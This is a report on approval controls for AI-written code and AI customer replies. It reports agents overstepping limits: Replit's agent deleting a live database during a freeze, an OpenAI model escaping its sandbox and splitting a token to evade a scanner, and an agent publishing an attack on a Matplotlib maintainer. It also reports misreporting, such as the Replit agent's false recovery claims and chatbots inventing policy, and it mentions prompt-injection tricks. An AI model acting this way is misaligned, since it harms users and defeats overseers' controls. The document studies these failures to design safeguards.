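# Approval controls for AI-written code changes and customer messages

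## What are approval gates, and why do AI-written changes and messages strain them?

An approval gate is a point in a process that an item cannot pass until a named person or system has approved it. Software companies use these gates for changes to their products, and customer service departments use them for refunds, offers and sensitive letters. Most of the gates date from when people wrote both the code and the letters, but AI systems now write a good deal of both. Some systems only suggest text for a person to use. Others, called agents, work through a task over many steps, run programs and use tools, and submit the finished work themselves. More items therefore reach the gate, and often nobody has read them closely before the reviewer opens them.

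### From a proposed change to a live product

Suppose an online shop charges customers on some islands the wrong delivery fee. An engineer passes the complaint to a coding agent, which finds the faulty calculation, corrects it in a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request. A pull request is a proposed code change that its author submits for review, showing the lines to add or remove and the reason for them. (GitLab, a code-hosting company, calls it a merge request; Meta calls it a diff.) A pull request that an AI agent both writes and submits is an agent-authored change. The live shop has not changed yet, and the engineer can still reject the fix by closing the request.

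Automated tests, which come next, are small programs that run the product's code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. For example, a test might check that delivering a two-kilogram order to a given island costs £9. Many teams configure their projects so that a failed test blocks the change. But a test can only check what its author thought to expect, and the author may now be an AI system too. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team in Google's Office of the CTO that made test coverage mandatory and has AI generate the tests. If an agent misreads the task and then also writes the test, the test may confirm the misreading.

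Then a person reads the change, asks questions, and approves the request or sends it back. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026), an engineer who writes books on programming with AI, says the change's author should give the reviewer a sentence or two on its purpose, proof that it works (test results, screenshots or logs), a note on how risky it is and which parts AI wrote, and one or two places where human judgement would help most. Osmani also observes that teams still require a human to sign off, while developers who work alone increasingly do not read everything their agents produce and rely on tests to catch errors. Human review is therefore a rule that teams choose to enforce rather than a requirement of the technology.

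Teams that do enforce it usually add separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. Similarly, in accounting, the clerk who enters a payment may not also release it. Agents make the rule harder to apply. If the engineer in the example asks the agent for a fix and then approves the agent's pull request, the record lists an author and an approver, but only one person was involved.

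Once the request has its approvals, a person or an automated system merges it, adding the change to the shared code from which the company builds its product. Meta calls this landing. The change reaches customers only when the company deploys it by putting the new version on the servers or phones where they use the product. Deployment can follow within minutes or wait for a weekly release. Many companies deploy in stages, starting with a small share of customers, so that an engineer who sees a problem, such as failing payments, can halt the release before it reaches everyone else.

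### From a customer's question to a sent reply

A customer on one of the islands now writes to ask why her delivery cost £18 and whether she can have some of it back. Software sorts the message. This is the shop's first chance to keep the AI out, by sending certain subjects, such as legal threats or refunds above a set sum, straight to a person. Otherwise the AI system looks up the order and the refund policy and writes an answer. The shop may then run a grounding check, which tests whether the organisation's own records or policy text support each claim in the answer. In this case, it would check whether she paid £18 and whether the policy allows a partial refund.

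The next step depends on how the shop has set up the system. In draft mode, the AI writes the message and a person decides whether to send it. That person can also correct the draft, discard it, or escalate it to someone with more authority or knowledge. In auto-approval mode, software approves the message without a human reviewing it first. The reply goes out as soon as it passes the automated checks, perhaps a few seconds after the question came in.

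The approval route for customer messages is shorter than the one for code, and in draft mode it usually has a single approver. That person also has less time. A pull request can wait until tomorrow without much harm, but a customer in a live chat will give up after a few minutes, so a careful approver causes visible delays that a careless one does not.

### Before, during and after the act

Code changes and customer messages both face three kinds of gates. With approval before the act, nothing happens until a person has looked at the item and agreed to it. This is the only kind that applies human judgement to every item in time to prevent harm. It also takes the most staff time, because someone must spend some minutes on each item, and the item waits until someone is free.

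Automated checks run while a change or message is on its way out. They include the tests on a pull request, the grounding check on a reply, and a monitor that halts a staged deployment when errors rise. They run on everything and take almost no human time per item. Traditional checks find only the faults that somebody foresaw, which is one reason companies have begun to add AI reviewers. These are AI systems that read a proposed change and comment on it, approve it or block it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's model, Claude, reads proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge.

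Sampling afterwards takes less staff time than approval because a person reads only some of the items, after they have all taken effect. A shop that sends 10,000 AI-written replies a week might have a supervisor read 200 of them. If one reply in a hundred is wrong, 100 wrong replies go out each week and the supervisor can expect to see two, so sampling does little for the customers who received the other 98. In about one week in seven, the sample will contain no wrong replies. Over time, the shop can use sampling to learn how often the system errs and on which subjects, and then tighten the other controls.

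Companies mix these kinds of gates, sometimes within one decision. Boonstra's team works across time zones and lost up to twelve hours whenever a change had to wait for a colleague to wake up. The team introduced conditional approval, in which the reviewer approves a change on condition that it later passes the tests. The reviewer still judges the design, but the final check on whether the code works is automated.

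### What a company can take back

If the corrected delivery fee turns out to be wrong in some new way, the engineers can revert it with another change that restores the old code. Reverting changes is ordinary work at Google, and the company counts how often it happens. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* quotes Pichai as saying that in the four weeks after Google's engineers got Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, there were 30% more changelists (Google's term for code submissions) and about a third fewer rollbacks (reverted changelists). Pichai is describing his own company's product over a very short period, and as Mint points out, the figures do not establish that AI caused the improvement. The rollback count also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

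A reply has no equivalent. Some mail programs offer to "undo" sending, but they only hold the message back for a few seconds. Some chat services let the sender delete a message, but the other person may already have read it. Once the customer has read that she will get £9 back, the shop can only pay or write again to explain that it will not, and by then she may have acted on the first message.

The contrast has limits, because reverting code doesn't undo what it did in the meantime, such as charging cards, deleting records, or showing private data to strangers. Code can also send messages. Boonstra describes an agent in auto-approve mode that was asked to create a button, then clicked it and sent false emails to fifty colleagues, which removing the button would not have undone. It is therefore more useful to distinguish effects that stay inside the company's systems from effects that reach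 someone outside its control. Most code changes have only internal effects for some time, while a message reaches someone outside as soon as it is sent.

A company can approve a code change on moderate evidence if it deploys in stages, watches closely and can revert quickly. With messages, almost all the protection has to come before sending. A code change can still deserve at least as much scrutiny as a message, because a bad change can break the shop for all customers at once, while a bad reply usually misleads only one. But an AI system that has misunderstood the refund policy may repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks.

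### How much of the code AI now writes

The best-known figures come from two companies that build AI models, one of which is Google. McKenna (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google. In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026) put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. He added that engineers had approved this code, but he did not say what counts as generated. The figure might include both lines that software completed and whole changes written by an agent. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that by October 2026 he was calling the number "meaningless" because AI now influences all the code that Google touches.

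Anthropic defines its figure more clearly. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes code generated by other software, not typed by people. Its leaders have also given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experiments that never become part of the product.

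Anthropic gave a newer figure in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Part of the apparent ten-point rise since May may come from a change in what was measured. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a contribution in the filing or disclose how much of the generated code reaches production without human edits.

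The figures of 75% at Google and 80% at Anthropic do not show that the two companies are at a similar point, because they measure different things. Both are also self-reported by companies that sell the AI that does the writing, and Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that no third party has verified several of its operating figures. The two firms do not represent the industry either. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) calls the wider share unmeasured and cites a survey by Sonar, which sells software for checking code. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, a looser measure than either company's and one based on people's impressions. The exact share is uncertain everywhere, but there is little doubt that it is rising.

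### Cheap to produce, slow to check

Even if AI wrote 80% of the code, reviewers would have no more to read than before unless the total grew, and it has grown. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Business Standard, citing the share filing, puts the figure for the three months to the end of September at more than 45 times the 2024 average. That jump in one quarter is so steep that the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

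Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But quantity matters a great deal to reviewers, because useless lines also take time to read. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would need four hours a day to read eight times the volume with the same care, and more than 22 hours to read 45 times the volume. Long before that point, a team has to read less closely or let software do some of the reading.

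Meanwhile, Anthropic says that writing code or running an experiment now takes "almost nothing in human time", though it still uses computing power. Both Anthropic and Boonstra's team have found that human review has become a new bottleneck. Osmani gives an example from outside the large firms. The volunteers and engineers who maintain the programming language OCaml turned down a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request that was not necessarily bad. Nobody had time to review it, and the maintainers found AI-written code more tiring to review than human code.

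Anthropic compares the situation to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the parts of a process that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a customer support worker needs five minutes to write a reply, but only one minute to read and approve a draft that the AI produces in seconds. Draft mode raises her output from twelve replies an hour to sixty. A faster AI would not raise it further, because her reading time is now the limit. To exceed sixty, she would have to spend less than a minute on each draft or send some replies without reading them.

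## Which failures are the gates meant to catch?

A team that cannot review every code change and message has to decide which ones to skip, and that depends on what might be wrong with them. Faulty code may calculate the wrong result, let an attacker in, do more than anyone asked for, or bring down many systems at once. Faulty messages may misstate the company's rules, promise money, reveal private data, or reach the wrong person. A control that catches one of these failures may not catch another. In some of the best-documented cases, the AI agent caused damage without passing through a gate, so a stricter gate would not have helped.

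### Errors that pass the tests

A logic error is a mistake in code that runs normally but gives the wrong result. Suppose the online shop's agent corrects the delivery fee by charging every island the mainland price. That is right for the island where the complaint came from, and the agent's test checks only that island, so the test passes. But the courier charges more for six other islands, and the shop now loses money on every parcel it sends there. No page crashes, and the undercharged customers don't complain. A reviewer who knows the courier's price list could catch the mistake. So could a monitor on the average delivery fee, if someone had set one up.

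IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* quotes two heads of software companies on why AI systems make such mistakes. Spiros Xanthos of Resolve AI argues that most of what a model needs to know is in the live system, with its databases and connections to outside services, rather than in the code. Engineers learn how that system behaves over years of working with it. John Callery-Coyne of ReflexAI says that models can produce code from a simple prompt but are "much weaker" at respecting the complicated structure of a large company's existing code. Neither offers measurements, but if they are right, a risky change should go to a reviewer who has run the live system rather than to whichever colleague is free.

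Tests also pass despite security flaws, because most simulate a customer rather than an attacker. Cross-site scripting, a common flaw, lets an attacker plant a program on a web page that then runs in the browser of anyone who visits. IT Brew cites a finding by Veracode, which sells software security checks, that 45% of AI-generated code contains vulnerabilities. Veracode has a commercial interest in a high number, and without a comparable figure for human-written code, the finding doesn't show whether AI does worse. But even a much lower rate would make it unsafe for a team to check only a sample of its agent-authored changes for security.

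Security scanners, which search code for known patterns of flaws, can find many cases of cross-site scripting without human help. They are weaker on flaws that depend on what the software is for. If the shop's order page shows an order to anyone who types in its number, the code may contain no suspicious pattern, so a human or AI reviewer has to ask who should be able to see the order.

### Changes that do too much

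An engineer who asks an AI to correct one fee might receive a pull request that also updates the payment software and deletes a file that looks unused but that the warehouse needs once a month. Each extra change might be sensible, but nobody asked for it, and a reviewer who expects three changed lines may skim the rest. The reviewer can spot the extra changes by comparing the list of changed files with the request. Software can do a rough version of this check by blocking changes to files that the task should not touch.

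Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the number of systems or customers that a fault affects. A mistake on the page for island deliveries has a small blast radius, but the same mistake in the component that calculates every price in the shop could stop all sales. Whoever writes a change often underestimates its blast radius, since the shared component may serve systems they have never seen. A staged deployment limits the damage even when nobody foresaw it. Many companies also require an additional approval for changes to their most critical systems.

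### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's outages of early 2026 are the best-known case of a large blast radius in which AI may have played a part, though the company and the press disagree about how large a part. The dispute began with outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, which the Financial Times linked to Amazon's own AI coding tools, including one named Kiro. The Stack quotes the newspaper's source, a senior Amazon employee, as saying that engineers "let the AI [agent] resolve an issue without intervention". According to GeekWire, Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption to a single service in one region in December 2025. Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role", meaning incorrectly set access permissions, and said the same could happen with any tool or with manual work. It called the report of a second AWS incident "entirely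 false". Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of the company, describes the proposed remedy as mandatory peer review for AI-generated changes to live systems.

About three weeks later, in early March, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week. In the longest, shoppers could not check out, see their account information or look up prices for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that millions of customers were affected. The official explanation was a faulty software update, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*.

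Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, wrote to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". He devoted the weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the outages. The Financial Times obtained his email and a briefing for the meeting. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes the briefing, which describes a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and links them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The causes it lists include new uses of generative AI for which safeguards "are not yet fully established". Roytburg, citing the newspaper's reporting, adds that the pattern of incidents went back to the third quarter of the previous year and that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

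Amazon replied in a public statement that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also says that reviewing outages is a routine part of the weekly meeting.

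The briefing and Amazon's statement could both be accurate. A change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted, even if the AI wrote none of the code. The two documents also seem to cover different periods, since the briefing describes a pattern over several months and the statement counts the outages of about one week. Amazon has said that it has "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools". The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has released no data that would let outsiders analyse the causes.

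The Financial Times also reported a new approval gate at Amazon. According to The Decoder's summary, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted code change. Amazon said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements are false and that the newspaper has corrected some of its first claims. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

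Roytburg, citing documents that CNBC obtained, describes a narrower measure. Treadwell wrote that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" into deployments that affect the most critical parts of the shop. Whether such a gate applies depends on which system a change affects, regardless of who wrote the change or with what tools. The Financial Times may have reported a plan that Amazon later narrowed, or it may have misread the plan. Until someone publishes the text of a rule, the only evidence for the senior sign-off is a press report that Amazon denies, and other firms should not copy it as Amazon's established practice.

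The rule also seems unlikely to have prevented the one incident that Amazon attributes partly to an AI tool. A senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date might have spotted the error, but a reviewer normally sees only the change, not the advice behind it. A rule that covered only agent-authored changes would have missed the incident because a person made the change. Amazon's diagnosis points instead to limiting how far any single mistake can spread, which works whether the mistake starts with a person, a wiki or a model.

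A sign-off rule also needs reviewers, and Last Week in AWS objects that mandatory peer review depends on the staff Amazon has been laying off. Roytburg counts about 14,000 corporate jobs cut in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Most of the October cuts fell on middle managers, so the totals don't show how many experienced code reviewers the company lost.

### Damage without a pull request

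Amazon's "misconfigured role" points to a weakness that code review can't fix. A merge gate controls what enters the shared code, but an agent with permission to act on the live system can do harm without proposing any code. This happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was building an app on Replit, where users describe what they want and an AI agent writes and runs the code.

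After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database. By SaaStr's own account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, during which nobody may change the system, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so the agent could still run any command it could run before. SaaStr says that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit also used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised, so an experiment on the development side could destroy the live records.

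Reviewing every line of every pull request would not have caught the deletion, because it was a command, not a proposed code change. Replit could have stopped it by keeping the live data in a separate database or denying the agent permission to delete anything there. It could also have placed an approval gate in front of destructive commands, so that the software would not run them until a person agreed.

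The agent's replies then stated, incorrectly, that Lemkin could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. NDTV reports that Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. If that is true, it matters for ordinary code review too, because reviewers often rely on test results that the agent supplies. A team can avoid the problem by running the tests on a system that the agent cannot alter.

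Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Press reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, but this is poor evidence of the cause because a language model generated it in response to a question. Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can discuss an idea with the agent without risk to their code. According to Replit's current documentation, each published app gets its own production database. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

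### Agents that publish without approval

Lemkin got his data back because the damage stayed inside Replit's systems. In two cases from 2026, coding agents instead released something to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model found a significant improvement for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

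OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. To do so, it had to get out of its sandbox, an isolated environment OpenAI had set up to block outside access. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then opened the pull request. Earlier models had failed to find such weaknesses and had given up on that part of the task.

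OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by a competitor's AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. The contest's merge gate did not protect OpenAI, because a merge gate protects the project that receives the code. Opening a pull request on a public site publishes its contents, and closing it does not undo that. Only a control on OpenAI's side, between the model and the internet, could have kept the method private.

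A second incident in the same disclosure shows how such a control can fail. The model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem from the servers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and joined them only while the program was running, so the scanner never received the complete string. OpenAI concluded that each step may look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. An approval gate that shows a person one action at a time has the same weakness.

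OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the entire session, can halt it, and alerts the user. When the company replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The replay is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI was testing its own safeguards on its own model and gave no catch rate.

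The other case began with a merge gate that worked as intended. In February 2026, an AI agent with the account name crabby-rathbun opened a pull request for Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets anyone set up an agent that acts on the internet on its own. According to the programmer Willison (2026), the request responded to a "Good first issue", a label for easy tasks, and was meant to bring a minor gain in speed.

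Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, closed it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that the project requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

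The agent responded by publishing an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog that attacked Shambaugh by name, and it posted a link under the closed request. Shambaugh found from the account's activity records that the article appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of day-and-night work. He takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The article also had an effect, since about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

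The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In the account that Shambaugh published, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces the file that defined the agent's personality, which includes the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." An anonymous account is hard to check, but Shambaugh believes the operator did not plan the attack.

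Matplotlib's maintainers could keep the agent's code out of their project, but they had no control over its blog. The operator did, and could have required the agent to save each article as a draft for review. A reviewer would have needed only a minute or two to see that this one attacked a named volunteer. Instead, the operator told the agent not to ask, and left it running for six days after the article appeared.

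### Messages that get the rules wrong

Companies that answer customers with AI face the same risk on a larger scale, because the system's only function is to publish text. One common failure is an answer that misstates the company's rules. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes one such case in detail.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date of the ticket. Moffatt booked at full price, flew, and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused because its policy did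 not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the web page that set out this policy.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on that page, and that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called the second argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

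The sum is small, and the decision does not show that a language model invented the rule. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so a person may have written the faulty answer in advance. The case is still useful for choosing controls because the answer plainly contradicted the policy. A grounding check could have caught the error by comparing the two. If people wrote the answers in advance, one careful reading before launch would have been enough.

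In April 2025, an AI support system for Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, told a customer about a policy that did not exist. Customers had found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between devices. One who wrote to support received an email from "Sam", the AI system, which, according to Fortune, described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Some users reported that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the founders of the company that makes Cursor, then wrote on Reddit that it had "no such policy".

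Air Canada had a written rule that contradicted its chatbot's answer, but Cursor had no rule about using two devices. Software that looks only for contradictions between a reply and the policy documents could therefore have caught Air Canada's error but might have passed Cursor's. A check that rejects any statement about policy without supporting text could have caught both. It will also block some correct replies because nobody has written down the support for them, and a person will then have to review those.

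Cursor's email also discouraged customers from reporting a fault, because it said the logouts were intentional when they had some other cause. A support worker who read several complaints about the logouts in one morning might have asked the engineers what had changed.

A related failure is the unauthorised promise, where the AI system commits the company to something instead of describing a rule. The shop's refund policy might entitle a customer to £9, but after several angry messages the AI offers her £50 and free delivery for a year. A grounding check may miss this because "we will refund you £50" describes a future action, not anything in the company's records. It is more reliable to cap what the AI can grant at £10 in the payment software and hold any reply that mentions a larger sum until a person approves it.

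### True messages that still do harm

An accurate reply can still be one the company should never send. Suppose two of the shop's customers share a name. One asks where her parcel is, and the AI looks up the other's order and replies with that woman's address and purchases. The reply passes the grounding check because every statement matches the shop's records, but the check doesn't test whether this customer has a right to the information. A person approving the draft could easily miss the mix-up too, because the reply reads well. It is safer to limit which records the AI can open before it drafts anything. If the customer has to log in first and the AI can see only her account, it can't reveal another customer's address.

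Sometimes the text is right but goes to the wrong person. The AI may pick an old email address from the customer's file, or send one customer's answer to everyone who asked a similar question. A mistake can quickly reach many people, as when Boonstra's agent sent false emails to fifty colleagues. A reviewer who checks only the wording will not notice a wrong recipient. Software can prevent most of these errors by taking the recipient's address from the original question instead of letting the AI choose it, and by holding any message addressed to more than a few people.

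Customers may also try to manipulate the system. One might claim that a manager has already agreed to a full refund. Another might use prompt injection, writing an instruction to ignore the refund policy in the hope that the AI will obey it as if it came from the company. A reader who commented on Shambaugh's blog reported seeing many prompt injection attempts aimed at the Matplotlib agent. Nobody has confirmed that count, but the attempts take almost no effort to make. Telling the AI to resist them provides limited protection because that instruction is also just text, as Lemkin's eleven warnings were. Limits on refunds and access to records are more reliable in separate software that customers cannot send instructions to. A supervisor who reads a sample of old conversations can also recognise a trick that is spreading among customers.

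The last failure is a correct reply that leaves out the help a customer urgently needs. For example, a customer writes that the shop has charged her card twice and that she now has no money for food until Friday, then asks when her parcel will arrive. The AI gives her only the correct delivery date. The reply passes every automated check because it contains no false claims, promises or private data, but she needed someone who could refund her that day. The shop's best chance to catch this is to send any message that mentions hardship, illness or death to a person before the AI writes anything. A sorting system that looks only for fixed words will miss customers who describe their trouble indirectly, so customers also need an easy way to ask for a human.

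Air Canada could have treated bereavement as such a subject. But an employee who speaks to the customer may not find the error. Moffatt also telephoned the airline on 11 November, and an employee said roughly what the reduced fare would be. The tribunal had no evidence that they discussed whether a passenger could claim it after travelling. If the customer has no reason to mention what the chatbot said, an employee who answers only the customer's question cannot correct the mistake.

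### Matching the controls to the failures

The table lists each failure with an example and the controls that could have caught it. The examples about the shop are invented.

| Failure | Example | Control that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error that passes the tests | The shop charges every island the mainland delivery fee | A reviewer who knows the courier's prices; a monitor on the average fee |
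| Security flaw | The shop's order page shows an order to anyone who types its number | A human or AI reviewer who asks who should have access; scanners for flaws with a known pattern |
| Change beyond the task | A corrected fee arrives with a deleted warehouse file | Comparison of the changed files with the request |
| Damage to many systems at once | Amazon's retail site, March 2026: one mistake spread further than it should have | Staged deployment; limits on how far one change can reach |
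| Direct action on live data | Replit, July 2025: the agent deleted a live database during a freeze | Separate databases; no permission to delete; approval before destructive commands |
| Publication against instructions | OpenAI, disclosed July 2026: the model opened a public pull request | A stronger sandbox; a monitor that follows the whole session |
| Publication that nobody reviewed | Matplotlib, February 2026: the agent attacked a maintainer on its blog | Draft mode, with the operator approving each article |
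| Invented or misstated policy | Cursor, April 2025; Air Canada, November 2022 | A grounding check that requires supporting text for each statement about policy |
| Unauthorised promise | The shop's AI offers £50 where the policy allows £9 | A refund limit in separate software; human approval above it |
| Disclosure of personal data | The shop's AI reveals the address of a customer with the same name | Login before the conversation; access to that customer's records only |
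| Wrong recipient | Boonstra's example: an agent sent false emails to fifty colleagues | An address that the AI cannot choose; a hold on messages to many people |
| Manipulation by the customer | A customer tells the shop's AI to ignore the refund policy | Limits that the AI cannot change; sampling of past conversations |
| Customer who needs a person | The shop's AI gives a delivery date to someone with no money for food | Sorting by subject before the AI answers; an easy way to ask for a human |

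## How does a merge gate work, step by step?

A merge gate is a set of rules, all of which a pull request must satisfy before anyone can merge it. The company sets the rules in the software that hosts its code. Each rule stops a different mistake or abuse, which is easiest to see by following a single pull request.

Suppose the online shop decides to refund the delivery fee to customers who cancel an order within an hour. An engineer assigns the task to Copilot, GitHub's AI coding agent. The agent changes the function that calculates refunds, which is in the payment code folder, and rewrites the help page about cancellations. A mistake on the help page would confuse some customers, but a mistake in the function could pay out the wrong sum thousands of times, so a good gate treats the two files differently even though they arrive together.

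### The agent's account and the protected branch

The agent should have its own account with its own permissions. If it used the engineer's account, the record would show the engineer as the author, and the agent could do whatever the engineer can. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) reports that the version of Copilot that runs on GitHub's servers asks permission by default before each action that writes something, but a team can switch to an "autopilot" mode.

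The agent works on a branch, a separate line of the code where edits affect nobody else. The shared code is also a branch, which most teams name "main". The shop makes main a protected branch, so the hosting software rejects any change that does not come through a pull request that meets the rules. Without this protection, the agent could write to main directly and skip every later check. Unlike Lemkin's code freeze at Replit, a protected branch works whether or not the agent reads or follows its instructions.

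### Tests and security scans

When the agent opens the pull request, the automated tests run. One checks that a customer who cancels after 59 minutes gets the delivery fee back, and another checks that a customer who cancels after 61 minutes does not. If either fails, the merge button stays locked.

Running tests on a change before anyone has reviewed it could expose passwords. On GitHub, the tests run in workflows, automated jobs that may have access to passwords for the company's other systems, and a change that alters a workflow could reveal them. GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, written while the agent was still in preview, explains that workflows would not start automatically after Copilot changed a pull request. A person first had to inspect the change, paying special attention to edits in the folder that defines the workflows, and then click a button to run them.

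The pull request also goes through security scans. If the cancellation form asks customers for a reason, and the new code pastes their answer into a database command, an attacker could type text that rewrites the command. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, builds a model of the code and searches it for patterns like this one. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026), Copilot's coding agent runs CodeQL on its own work, checks any outside software it adds against a database of known vulnerabilities, and looks for exposed passwords. The agent then tries to fix what it finds and reports this in the pull request summary.

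The shop should still scan the pull request itself, because the code may change after the agent's own scan. For example, a reviewer might add a faulty line while correcting something else. GitHub's AI reviewer can also flag exposed passwords and keys at this stage. GitHub's notice *Copilot code review* (17 November 2026) describes fixed patterns for detecting more than 500 known types of credential and an AI model for detecting those without a recognisable format.

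### Why passing the tests is not enough

The refund function could pass all these checks and still be wrong. If the page is slow and a customer presses "cancel" twice, the function might refund the fee twice. No test covers a double press, and the scanner finds no known security flaw.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has studied how often experts would reject code that passes its tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), it recruited four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written pull requests. Most of these had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies use to compare their models. The code came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not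 tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough to merge, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore scored each model as a percentage of that human baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

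A rejection did not always mean the code would have harmed anyone. The maintainers chose between three main reasons: poor code quality (such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards), damage to other code, and failure to fix the problem properly. Only the last two resemble the double refund. Some changes in both groups had passed every test, so a gate made only of tests would have let them in.

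The study is weaker evidence about how useful agents are. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer's comments. METR says it is not claiming a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The maintainers worked on old problems, could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the human changes. However, METR told them to ignore whether a change came with proper tests, which favoured the AI systems. The study covers three projects and one set-up for running the models, and its newest model dates from 2025, so current models may do better. METR found only weak signs that the gap was widening over time, and these largely disappeared when it counted only the models that led the field at their release.

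Tests seem to reject good changes less often than they pass bad ones. METR had the maintainers review a small group of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the grader had rejected a valid solution for only one of those problems. The sample was not random, but it suggests that failing the tests is a good reason to block a change, and a much stronger reason than passing them is to merge one.

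### Code owners and required approvals

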